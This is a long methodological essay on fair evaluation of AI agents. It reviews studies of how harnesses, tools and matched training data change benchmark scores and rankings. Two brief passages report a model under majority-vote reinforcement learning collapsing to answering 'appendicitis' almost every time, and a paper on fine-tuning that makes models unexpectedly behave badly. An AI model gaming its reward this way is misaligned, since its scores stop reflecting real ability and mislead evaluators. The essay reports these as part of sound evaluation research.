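These studies disagree mainly because they tested different models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) on a public coding leaderboard, which left little room for a model effect. They also made one harness deliberately bare. Shi and colleagues included models as unequal as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-nano. One of Wang and colleagues' models scored near zero on two of the four kinds of task in every harness.

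The shares in Zhang and colleagues' grid depend heavily on which harnesses and models are included. Without the minimal harness, the harness share of the variation in the remaining average scores falls to 71% and the interaction rises to 25%. If all three harnesses stay and an invented fourth model scores 20 points below Kimi K2.6 in each, the model share rises to 83% and the harness share drops to 16%, although the full harness still beats the minimal one by nearly 10 points on average. The selection of real models had a similar effect in *MedicalHarness*. On the long patient histories, variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models for all five models, but 1.45 times for the three featured in the main results.

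A variance share therefore describes one grid and is weak evidence about harnesses in general. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable capability, so the other two studies don't refute it. But choosing models for their similar scores makes a small model share much more likely. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the leaderboard scores they used to establish comparability themselves depend on harnesses.

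Differences in points are easier to reuse in another decision because they stay the same when more models are added to the grid. Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 13 points to GLM-5.1's score and 8.5 to each of the other models' scores.

### Changing only the harness

Studies that keep the model fixed also disagree, and some find almost no average effect. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested whether makers' own harnesses solve more coding tasks than deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from several makers. The 80 tasks came from private software projects and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model attempted every task twice in each harness:

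| Model | Native harness (%) | Neutral harness (%) | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. But the intervals include gains or losses of several points, so they don't show that the harnesses are equally good.

The average for Claude Opus 4.8 may combine two opposite effects. In the native harness, it scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest tasks, which nearly cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so another study needs to confirm the pattern. If it is real, an evaluator could make either harness look better by changing the mix of tasks.

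The time limit also affects the result. With Claude Opus 4.8, 32 of 160 runs in the neutral harness reached the 20-minute limit, compared with one in the native harness. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed when time ran out, and 11 of those 32 runs had already produced a correct fix. If he had counted every timeout as a failure, the neutral harness would have scored about 43% and the native harness would have led by five to six points.

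Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions, several tools and automatic shortening of the history. mini-SWE-agent is a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Four of the models ran on the larger of two task sets. These are the scores from their first runs:

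| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | OpenCode (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5 | 66.6 | 69.7 |

Averaged over the four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The model accounts for about 94% of the variation in these twelve scores, the harness for 3%, and interaction and noise together for 3%. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, which uses tasks from the same benchmark, the model accounts for 3% of the variation and the harness for 87%.

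Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed between passing and failing. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. In *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, Dickson (2026) describes a similar finding from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who tested seven models in three coding harnesses. The choice of harness moved pass rates by only a few points.

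Other studies find much larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, the benchmark of practical tasks that the Merriam-Webster question comes from. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a harness that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a faulty connection to Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap from 28 points to 14.

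But ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The 28-point gap therefore reflects both the harness and the tools. The other two harnesses, planner-actor-rater and plan-first (which writes a complete plan before acting), had the same tools. On the harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% with planner-actor-rater and 86.0% with plan-first. On the easier level, GPT-5.5 scored 84.3% and 84.9%, respectively. So the harness can matter even when the tools match, but these cleaner comparisons show gaps smaller than 28 points.

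With the faulty runs excluded, Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models tested, had the largest gap between its best and worst harness on the harder level, though the difference in tools also affects this gap. These results don't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness because they should need less help.

When a model can take in only a small amount of text at once, its results can also depend heavily on the harness. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 coding tasks. One passed the whole conversation to the model. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, the same model solved 43 tasks in the first configuration and 72 in the second.

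Summarising the history made little difference in *MedicalHarness* when models had their full context windows of 131,072 or 262,144 tokens, because the harnesses did so in only 2% to 5% of runs. Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the history, ran out of context in 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B on the hardest tasks, but most of those attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses.

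The studies that found small average effects mostly compared mature harnesses on coding tasks with plenty of room for the history. Large effects tend to occur when one harness is bare or built for another purpose, when the tools differ, or when the task reaches a limit that only one harness can handle. So an evaluator can expect two well-built coding harnesses to give similar averages, but should still check each pairing for a specific fault.

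### Interface fit

Harnesses differ in how a model must call tools, and a model that calls them another way can fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues tested this by building a simple harness and changing one mechanism at a time. In the normal version, the prompt lists every tool, and the model calls each one by name. In the altered version, the model has the same tools but has to search for one and then call it through a general command named `tool_call`.

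Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools but tried to call them by name, and the harness rejected the calls. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on the clinical calculation tasks. The model usually recovered, so its score stayed at 0.10 out of 1, but it used three times as many tokens. On the long patient histories, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.74. GPT-OSS-120B lost points on all four kinds of task, including 0.15 of its original 0.18 on the web portals, although that loss varied widely between runs.

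The problem also affects harnesses that people use. Hermes, one of the five in the main grid, has its own tool search. When Wang and colleagues switched it off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on 12 web portal tasks rose from 0.17 to 0.50. They recommend making a tool directly callable once the model has found it, as Claude Code does.

Fit also depends on how a harness handles replies that reach the length limit. In Liu and Han's results, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set. This model's replies sometimes reached the limit. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. A larger limit raised OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, though a change of this size could be due to chance. OpenCode isn't worse with every model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,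 it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

Many of the differences between harnesses in *MedicalHarness* likewise came from whether the agent delivered an answer. When Wang and colleagues compared the harnesses on questions that every harness had answered, scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 for eight of ten combinations of model and task type. The share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54. Some models found the answer but gave it in their final message instead of the required file. Wang and colleagues accepted answers from either place, and found that counting only the file would have changed the ranking of the harnesses.

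These faults are usually easy to spot in the logs and easy to fix, but whether to fix them depends on what the evaluator is testing. Wang and colleagues kept most settings as released and changed a few that stopped a harness from finishing the tasks. For example, they raised OpenClaw's reply-length limit, which had been cutting off tool calls on 15 of the 32 calculation tasks. Such changes are reasonable when comparing models, but a comparison of products should publish the unmodified version's score, because users get the faulty default.

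### Models trained inside a harness

A model trained on trajectories from one harness learns that harness's call formats, error messages and ways of finishing a task. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that fine-tuning varied far less. A common harness can therefore penalise a specialised open agent heavily. But if the evaluator uses the open agent's harness for every model, the other models must use an interface that only the open agent was trained on.

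Despite this dependence, a maker's own harness isn't always the best one for its models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks in DeepSeek's command-line harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. In *MedicalHarness*, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex on all four kinds of task. On the web portals, it scored 0.26 in Claude Code and zero in Codex. An evaluator who assumes that the maker's harness is best could therefore understate what a model can do.

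Training a model in several harnesses might make it less dependent on any one of them, but the evidence so far is limited. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compares models trained across harnesses with models trained within one. In three pairs of training runs, the solve rates on about 500 held-out tasks differed by +0.62, +0.05 and −0.20 points. The test is weak because the models trained within one harness hardly improved on their starting model, which leaves little gain that could depend on the harness.

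Some harnesses also make decisions that the evaluator may want to attribute to the model. The full harness in Zhang and colleagues' grid detects when an agent is going in circles and returns it to an earlier state. This helps a model that can't notice the problem itself more than one that can. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026) argues that a score reflects the model only if the harness leaves the decisions to the model, and proposes "de-scaffolding", or removing such decision-making from the harness.

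A stripped-down harness is a good way to test whether a model can plan and correct its own mistakes. But it favours models that can manage without help, and its scores may be a poor guide to how well a model performs in products that provide that help.

### Choosing a harness

The choice of harness should depend on the claim. For a claim about finished products, each model should run as its maker ships it, and the report should name the harness and its version beside the model. The report shouldn't describe a harness from another source as the model's own.

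If the claim is about models or training methods, every model should run in the same harness, and testing whether the ranking depends on the harness takes at least two. Two models in two harnesses need only four sets of runs, plus reruns to measure noise. The harnesses should differ in something that could affect the results, such as how they handle tool calls or long histories, because agreement between two nearly identical harnesses is weak evidence. The claim can cover both harnesses if one model leads clearly in each. If a different model leads in each harness, the finding applies to particular pairings of model and harness, and averaging the results would hide that.

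A fine-tuned open agent should be tested both in the harness it trained in and in one that none of the compared developers built. The closed models and the open agent's base model should run in both harnesses. If the open agent wins only in its own harness, it may have learned to use that harness more than to do the task. That gain can still be useful to someone who plans to deploy the model and harness together.

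Evaluators also need to decide how to summarise a grid before they see the results. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three models in six coding harnesses. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one harness, compared with 62 for GLM-4.7-F. But it solved only 5 of those tasks in all six harnesses, while GLM-4.7-F solved 15. A developer who can try several harnesses may prefer Qwen3-Coder, and one who can't choose the harness may prefer GLM-4.7-F.

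Before comparing scores, the evaluator should confirm that every harness works properly with the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness and model scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A short pilot run can reveal rejected calls, cut-off replies and missing answers.

An evaluator who can afford only one harness and wants to make a claim about models should run every model in the same simple harness, one that none of the compared developers built. The evaluator should apply any fix to every model and name the harness in the claim, as in "model A solves more of these tasks than model B in mini-SWE-agent".

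## Giving every system the same training data

Two open agents can run with the same tools in the same harness and still differ in their training. When one outperforms the other, its makers usually credit a better training method or better data. To test either claim, an evaluator has to retrain the competing agents, which is possible only with open-weight models.

Developers have trained open models on recorded agent runs, called trajectories, since at least 2023, when FireAct and AgentTuning fine-tuned Llama 2 models on trajectories that came mainly from GPT-4. Many open agents are still trained this way. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-14B on 14,000 trajectories from OpenAI's o3, then used reinforcement learning. Some of such an agent's ability comes from the teacher model, some from the choice of questions and some from the training method, and only rerunning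 the training with some of these held fixed can separate their effects.

### The matching procedure

Suppose a group wants to know whether its new training method beats an existing one. It should:

1. Start both methods from the same release of the same base model.
2. Train on the same trajectories.
3. Use the same number of examples and the same number of passes through them.
4. Search equally hard for good settings for each method.
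5. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, which determine the order of the examples and other chance events in training.

The group then tests every trained model with the same tools, harness, budget and grader. With reinforcement learning, step 2 applies to the training questions instead. The group should also check that the training tasks don't repeat the test tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) does this by comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks.

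Matching the number of trajectories doesn't match the amount of text. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang and colleagues sampled 800 examples from each of three training sets for search agents and counted the tool calls in each trajectory. The average was 5.4 for ASearcher, 9.5 for DeepDive and 20.3 for their own set. But matching tokens instead would give the model trained on longer trajectories fewer questions to learn from. A group that can't run both comparisons should at least report the number of trajectories and tokens in each training set.

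Equally tuned models can end up with different settings. The learning rate controls how much each batch of examples changes the model, and a rate that suits one model may be too high for another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained every model at the same three learning rates and kept the version of each that did best on a separate set of validation questions. This gave each model an equal search for good settings without using the test questions to choose them. Researchers who tune their own method for weeks but run a rival's with its default settings can give their own a lead even if everything else matches.

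### Changing the method or changing the data

A claim about a training method needs fixed data and varying methods. Min, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *GOAT*, ran such a test with Llama-3-8B, which they trained to answer requests by calling several functions of online services in order. The model tended to memorise the particular values in its training calls, such as a film's title. They therefore tried "masking" those values, so that training no longer rewarded the model for reproducing them. They also tried self-distillation, which uses the original model's own predictions as softer targets. All three versions learned from the same data:

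| Training method | Selection accuracy, several services | Selection accuracy, one service | Success, several services (%) | Success, one service (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.0 | 51.3 | 12.0 | 9.9 |
| With self-distillation | 45.5 | 52.8 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| With masked values | 59.4 | 69.1 | 12.3 | 16.5 |

Selection accuracy is the number of functions that appear both in the agent's calls and on the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either. Success is the share of requests that the agent answered correctly, according to GPT-4.1. Masking raised selection accuracy by 15 to 18 points with the same training data, so the data can't explain that gain. Success rose by 6.6 points on requests that involve one service and by only 0.3 points on those that involve several. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due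 to chance.

Testing a claim about data requires the reverse design, with one method and several training sets. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used the same method to fine-tune the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four published sets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the training set. If a new training method comes with its own data, a gain of that size could come entirely from the data.

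Even this design can leave the cause unclear. *InfoAgent* split its o3 trajectories into those with fewer than 10 tool calls and those with at least 10, and trained the same model on each part. The model trained on short trajectories scored 2.8% on BrowseComp, and the one trained on long trajectories scored 7.1%. The gain could come from the longer runs, from the extra training text they contain, or from harder questions, since o3 probably needed more calls to answer those. But the model trained on long trajectories also ran out of room for its history on 80% of BrowseComp questions, compared with 5% for the other.

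### How a better method can turn out to be better data

The following numbers are invented. A group announces that its new method beats an old one by 10 points, 50 to 40. The new method used 10,000 trajectories from a strong teacher, while the old one had used 2,000 from a weak teacher. Two further training runs fill in the steps between them:

| Method | Teacher | Trajectories | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
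| Old | Weak | 2,000 | 40 |
| Old | Strong | 2,000 | 45 |
| Old | Strong | 10,000 | 48 |
| New | Strong | 10,000 | 50 |

In this order, the better teacher adds 5 points, the extra trajectories add 3 and the new method adds 2. A different order could give different amounts, as with training and tools earlier. But anyone who already has the 10,000 trajectories should expect the new method to add 2 points, not 10.

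In *GOAT*, Min and colleagues create training data with software that first runs a sequence of calls. A model then writes a request that the sequence would answer. Most earlier projects instead asked a language model to write a request and then work out the calls that would answer it. Min and colleagues argue that their "call-first" order avoids filling the training set with requests that the model could already handle.

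To compare the resulting data with those of an earlier project, ToolLLM, they trained Llama-3-8B on each and tested it on RestBench, which has 100 requests about the film database TMDB and 57 about the music service Spotify. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on GOAT data for services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace that ToolLLM also drew on. Together, the experiments give these success rates:

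| Training data | Services in the training data | TMDB (%) | Spotify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| ToolLLM | RapidAPI services | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| GOAT | RapidAPI services | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| GOAT | TMDB and Spotify | 12.0 | 21.1 |

The headline comparison is between ToolLLM's data and GOAT data made for the services in the test, and GOAT leads by 7.0 points on TMDB and 10.6 on Spotify. When GOAT's data come from RapidAPI, as ToolLLM's do, the lead falls to 5.0 points (five requests) on TMDB and 3.5 points (two requests) on Spotify. Most of the original lead on Spotify seems to come from training on Spotify's own functions.

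That practice helps a developer whose agent will always use the same services, which is the use Min and colleagues have in mind. It is weaker evidence that call-first examples teach tool use better in general. In a more direct test of the order, Llama-2-13B succeeded on 7.0% of TMDB requests with call-first data and 5.0% with instruction-first data. On Spotify, the rates were 28.1% and 17.5%. These results favour the call-first order, though the differences are only two requests on TMDB and six on Spotify.

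The models that wrote the training examples also differed. ToolLLM used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GOAT used Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Min and colleagues describe the Llama model as smaller and consider GOAT's lead more impressive for that reason. But the Llama model came out about a year later, and a smaller model can still write better training examples. Generating both sets with the same model would rule out the choice of model as an explanation for GOAT's lead.

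A fuller design crosses several base models with several training sets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which studies fine-tuning that unexpectedly makes models behave badly rather than tool use, does this with eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets under one training procedure. It includes matched harmless datasets as controls. If a change also appears after training on harmless data, the harmful content can't be its cause. Researchers comparing agents could use a similar control by also training on trajectories with the same format and length but less useful content. An improvement that appeared with both sets of trajectories would probably come from the format.

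### Models that arrive with different amounts of practice

These designs match only the training that the evaluator adds. Two base models may already differ in how much they were trained on the kind of task being tested, and their makers seldom publish enough to show it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such training "training on the test task". Unlike leakage, it does not expose the model to the test questions. A maker might include question-and-answer examples in the initial training text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes direct comparisons misleading.

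*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* proposes giving every model the same further training before testing. It compares this to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K sets school mathematics problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, when makers' reports began to mention practices that might amount to training on the test task. Then they fitted this equation:

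accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

C is the computation used in the model's initial training, and c is the point where scores begin to rise above r, the score from random guessing. α is the slope of that rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

The newer models' lead, θ, was initially 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for three passes on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead disappeared because the older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, as we would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

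The researchers then tested their remedy where they knew the cause of the gap. They took older models, gave copies of them extra practice, and compared the copies with the originals:

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before shared practice (points) | Gap after shared practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | Under 1 point |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | Under 1 point |
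| Older models with and without extra practice | MMLU | 8.6 | Under 1 point |
| Older models with and without extra practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | Under 1 point |

The extra practice reproduced a gap like the one between newer and older models, and further practice for both groups removed it.

Newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general, rather than memorising leaked test questions. Memorised answers should have helped in any question format, but the newer models' lead depended on the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by how likely it finds each possible answer. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with all the options listed for the model to choose from. On MMLU,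 moving away from the multiple-choice format reduced the lead from 6.8 points to less than 1.

Models with more initial training still scored higher after heavy practice, so the practice did not make all models look alike. The equation also fitted the scores even more closely than before. But the practice did change how model families compared. The Qwen 1.5 models had looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia without it, and every Pythia model had scored no better than chance. After practice, all three families improved with computation in much the same way.

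### What happens to rankings

The Train-before-Test study extended this idea to 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks. It fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 versions, and ranked the models on each benchmark with and without this fine-tuning. (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, who ran the study, are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built InfoAgent.)

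They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better 76% of the time before the practice and 88% of the time after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

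Agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, because fine-tuning could impose its own order. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025 before any fine-tuning. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order seems to come largely from the models themselves. The agreement was weaker, at 0.51, for models that their makers had already trained to follow instructions.

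The figure of 0.76 may be somewhat high for benchmarks in general, because the researchers excluded six benchmarks with anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of the models failing to improve. Giving every model the same training data may not work well on those benchmarks.

Giving every system the same training data also changes what developers gain by training for a benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks can have no stable outcome, meaning some developer can always do better by changing strategy. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing, under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

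Giving every system the same training data measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's "potential", or how well it does after adaptation. This is the right measure for a developer choosing a base model to fine-tune, but not for a company that will use a model as released, because the shared training removes an advantage the company would receive.

### The dispute over practice data

The choice of practice data can matter a great deal, as the 16% variation on MATH500 shows. Suitable data also may not exist. AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, has no official training set. MMLU has one, but Wang and Heckel point out that it consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, while the test covers general knowledge.

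Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice on MMLU's training set also closed the gaps on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag questions, so practice data need not closely resemble the test. That finding may not extend to mathematics, where examples can teach ways of solving problems as well as a format. Wang and Heckel measured the variation in only one model, so their result shows that a score depends on the practice data but not that the ranking does. Another practice set might raise or lower every model's score by a similar amount. An evaluator can check by repeating the comparison with a second practice set.

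Wang and Heckel's own solution, published in March 2026, needs no separate training set. It applies reinforcement learning to the test itself, in two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task.
2. The model answers the remaining test questions many times without seeing the correct answers. Each attempt earns a reward if it matches the model's own most common answer to that question.

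Choosing a different first question changed the final score on MATH500 by less than 1%. Training on test questions might still give a model an unfair advantage on them, so the researchers also trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. In a test with a small model on GSM8K, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, while fine-tuning on a large practice set took 32 times as long.

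Majority voting works only if the model starts with some ability. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, one model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because a constant answer always matches the majority.

Wang and Heckel applied both stages to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' reported lead over the base model averaged 27 points, but it almost disappeared after all the models had the same practice. Versions that had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. This suggests a strong teacher can add something that brief practice can't. A training recipe that uses such a teacher may therefore look better than its rivals only because of the teacher.

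The size of the reduction is less certain than it looks, because Wang and Heckel copied the "before" scores from earlier papers. For one Llama model, they report these results on MATH500:

| Version | Reported earlier (%) | After shared practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned with Oat-Zero | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The fine-tuned version's score fell, perhaps because the two tests used different settings. But that fall accounts for less than 4 of the 44 points by which the gap shrank, and the rest came from the base model's improvement.

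Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. The base model may have learned some reasoning during the hundreds of further training steps it needed to catch up, but most of the ability was probably there already, since it saw only one correct answer. Either way, a large gain over an unpractised base model is weak evidence for a particular training method if simple practice can produce nearly the same gain.

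The approach has not been tried on tool-using agents. Wang and Heckel note that majority voting is poorly suited to code generation, because correct programs can differ and agreement between attempts is not a reliable sign of success. They tested only the version of the medical benchmark that gives the model all the information at once. In the other version, which is closer to what an agent does, the model has to request examinations and test results. They left that version for later work.

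### The same tool-use data for several models

*GOAT* comes closer to giving every agent the same training data. Min and colleagues trained three open-weight models on data from the same pipeline and tested them on GOATBench, a benchmark the researchers built themselves. Besides selection accuracy and success, they measured invocation accuracy, which counts a call only if its arguments are also correct.

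| Model | Training | Selection, several services | Selection, one service | Invocation, several services | Invocation, one service | Success, several services (%) | Success, one service (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Before | 9.4 | 23.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | After | 22.4 | 23.6 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before | 9.7 | 18.2 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
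| Llama-3-8B | After | 59.4 | 69.1 | 26.5 | 33.8 | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | Before | 15.3 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | After | 59.5 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 14.0 | 30.9 |

After training, the two Llama models have almost the same selection accuracy on requests that involve several services, 59.4 and 59.5. The smaller model is about five points ahead on invocation accuracy. On success, it is behind, and the larger model's lead on requests that involve one service grew from 9.2 points before training to 14.4 after it. Reporting only selection accuracy on requests that involve several services could therefore give the false impression that the right data had brought the small model level with one almost nine times its size.

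Selection accuracy is also the measure this training was most likely to raise, because the main GOATBench test reuses call sequences from the training data with different values. On requests involving several services, GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 22.7 on selection, compared with 59.4 for the trained 8B model. Yet GPT-4.1 succeeded on 27.4% of those requests, and the 8B model on 12.3%. GPT-4.1 was also the grader and may have favoured its own answers, but a lead this large probably has other causes as well.

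Llama-3-8B still improved on a separate set of requests whose tools were absent from training, so the training taught it more than a list of familiar sequences. Its success rate rose from 13.5% to 21.2% on requests involving several services and from 21.2% to 28.8% on requests involving one.

Min and colleagues trained both the language model and the retriever, which selects the function descriptions the model sees, so the before-and-after rows don't isolate the effect of training the language model. The trained retriever included 81.5% of the correct descriptions among its top five, compared with 30.0% for the original. A model is unlikely to choose the right function without seeing its description, so some of the large rise in selection accuracy probably came from training the retriever. Testing the untrained language model with the trained retriever would show how much.

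The same pipeline also helped some models much more than others. On requests that involve several services, selection accuracy rose by 49.7 points for Llama-3-8B and by 13.0 for Qwen2-7B. This may be because a Llama model generated the data, making it better suited to other Llama models, or because the shared training settings suited Qwen2-7B poorly. Someone who tested the data only on Llama models would overestimate how much it helps Qwen2-7B. Each model was trained only once, so chance could also explain some of the smaller differences in the table.

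### Trajectories carry their tools and harness

A model can learn habits that suit the tools and harness in its training runs. Each trajectory contains the tools' outputs and the steps the teacher chose in response, so the model also learns when searching further is worthwhile. Training on identical trajectories therefore doesn't prepare two agents equally if only one will use the tools and harness that produced them.

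In *InfoAgent*, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the search tool matters during training by running the reinforcement learning stage with two different tools. One searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The other, which they built, searched the web, downloaded the pages and returned short extracts relevant to the query. Both versions of the agent had first learned from o3's trajectories.

| Search tool in training | Search tool in the test | BrowseComp (%) | BrowseComp-ZH (%) | Xbench-DS (%) | Calls per BrowseComp question |
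|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 1.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Wikipedia | Web | 6.7 | 14.3 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| Web | Web | 10.0 | 18.7 | 35.3 | 33.5 |

Giving the Wikipedia-trained agent the web tool for the test raised its BrowseComp score by 5.7 points. Training with the web tool too added another 3.3 points. An evaluator who gave both agents the web tool at test time would have matched their test tools but still found the 3.3-point gap caused by the difference in training tools.

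With the same web tool, the agent trained on Wikipedia also searched less, making 20.0 calls per BrowseComp question compared with 33.5 for the agent trained on the web. Extra Wikipedia searches had probably led to few rewards during training, so the first agent learned to stop early and still did so when it got a better tool.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the web-trained agent with the Wikipedia tool. Without that fourth score, we can't calculate the interaction between training tool and test tool, or tell whether each agent does best with the tool it was trained with. The web-trained agent might be better with both tools, or it might waste its extra calls on a source that doesn't contain the answer.

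Harnesses raise a similar problem. Min and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B before and after GOAT training in four harnesses. These are the success rates on requests that involve several services:

| Harness | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| ReAct, with requests split into instructions | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| Plans all calls first | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Plans all calls first, with requests split into instructions | 8.7 | 7.2 |

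Training raised success in two harnesses and lowered it in the other two. The main results use the harness that plans all calls first, where the gain is 5.1 points, but the untrained model did best in a different harness. When each version is tested in its own best harness, the gain falls to 2.2 points, from 10.1 to 12.3. These differences are small and come from single runs, but they show why an evaluator shouldn't test the untrained model only in the harness that suits the trained one.

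### Shared trajectory sets

Public training sets make data matching much easier, because a group can train its own model and a rival's on the same recordings. SWE-smith, which covers software tasks, and OpenThoughts-Agent both provide public training data. Agent Data Protocol (2025) converts 13 existing datasets with incompatible formats into a single format, from which researchers can produce training examples for different harnesses.

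Conversion can change the format of a tool call, but not what the original tool returned or how the teacher responded. If a trajectory comes from a harness that returned five short results per search, the teacher's next query is based on those five results, whatever format the trajectory is converted to. For a close comparison, an evaluator may have to record new trajectories in a harness that belongs to neither developer. It takes less work to keep the shared recordings and test both trained models in two harnesses, as described earlier.

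*What Limits Virtual Agent Application?* (Bu, Wu et al., 2025) trained two open agents, OS-Atlas-4B and UGround-V1-7B, on the same set of trajectories. Both agents operate computers and phones by looking at the screen. The paper built the trajectories and its benchmark, OmniBench, by combining simple subtasks into larger tasks. On OmniBench, which gives partial credit for the subtasks an agent completes, OS-Atlas scored 29.7 after training and UGround scored 34.4. Since both learned from the same data, the 4.7-point difference probably reflects the models they started from, including their different sizes.

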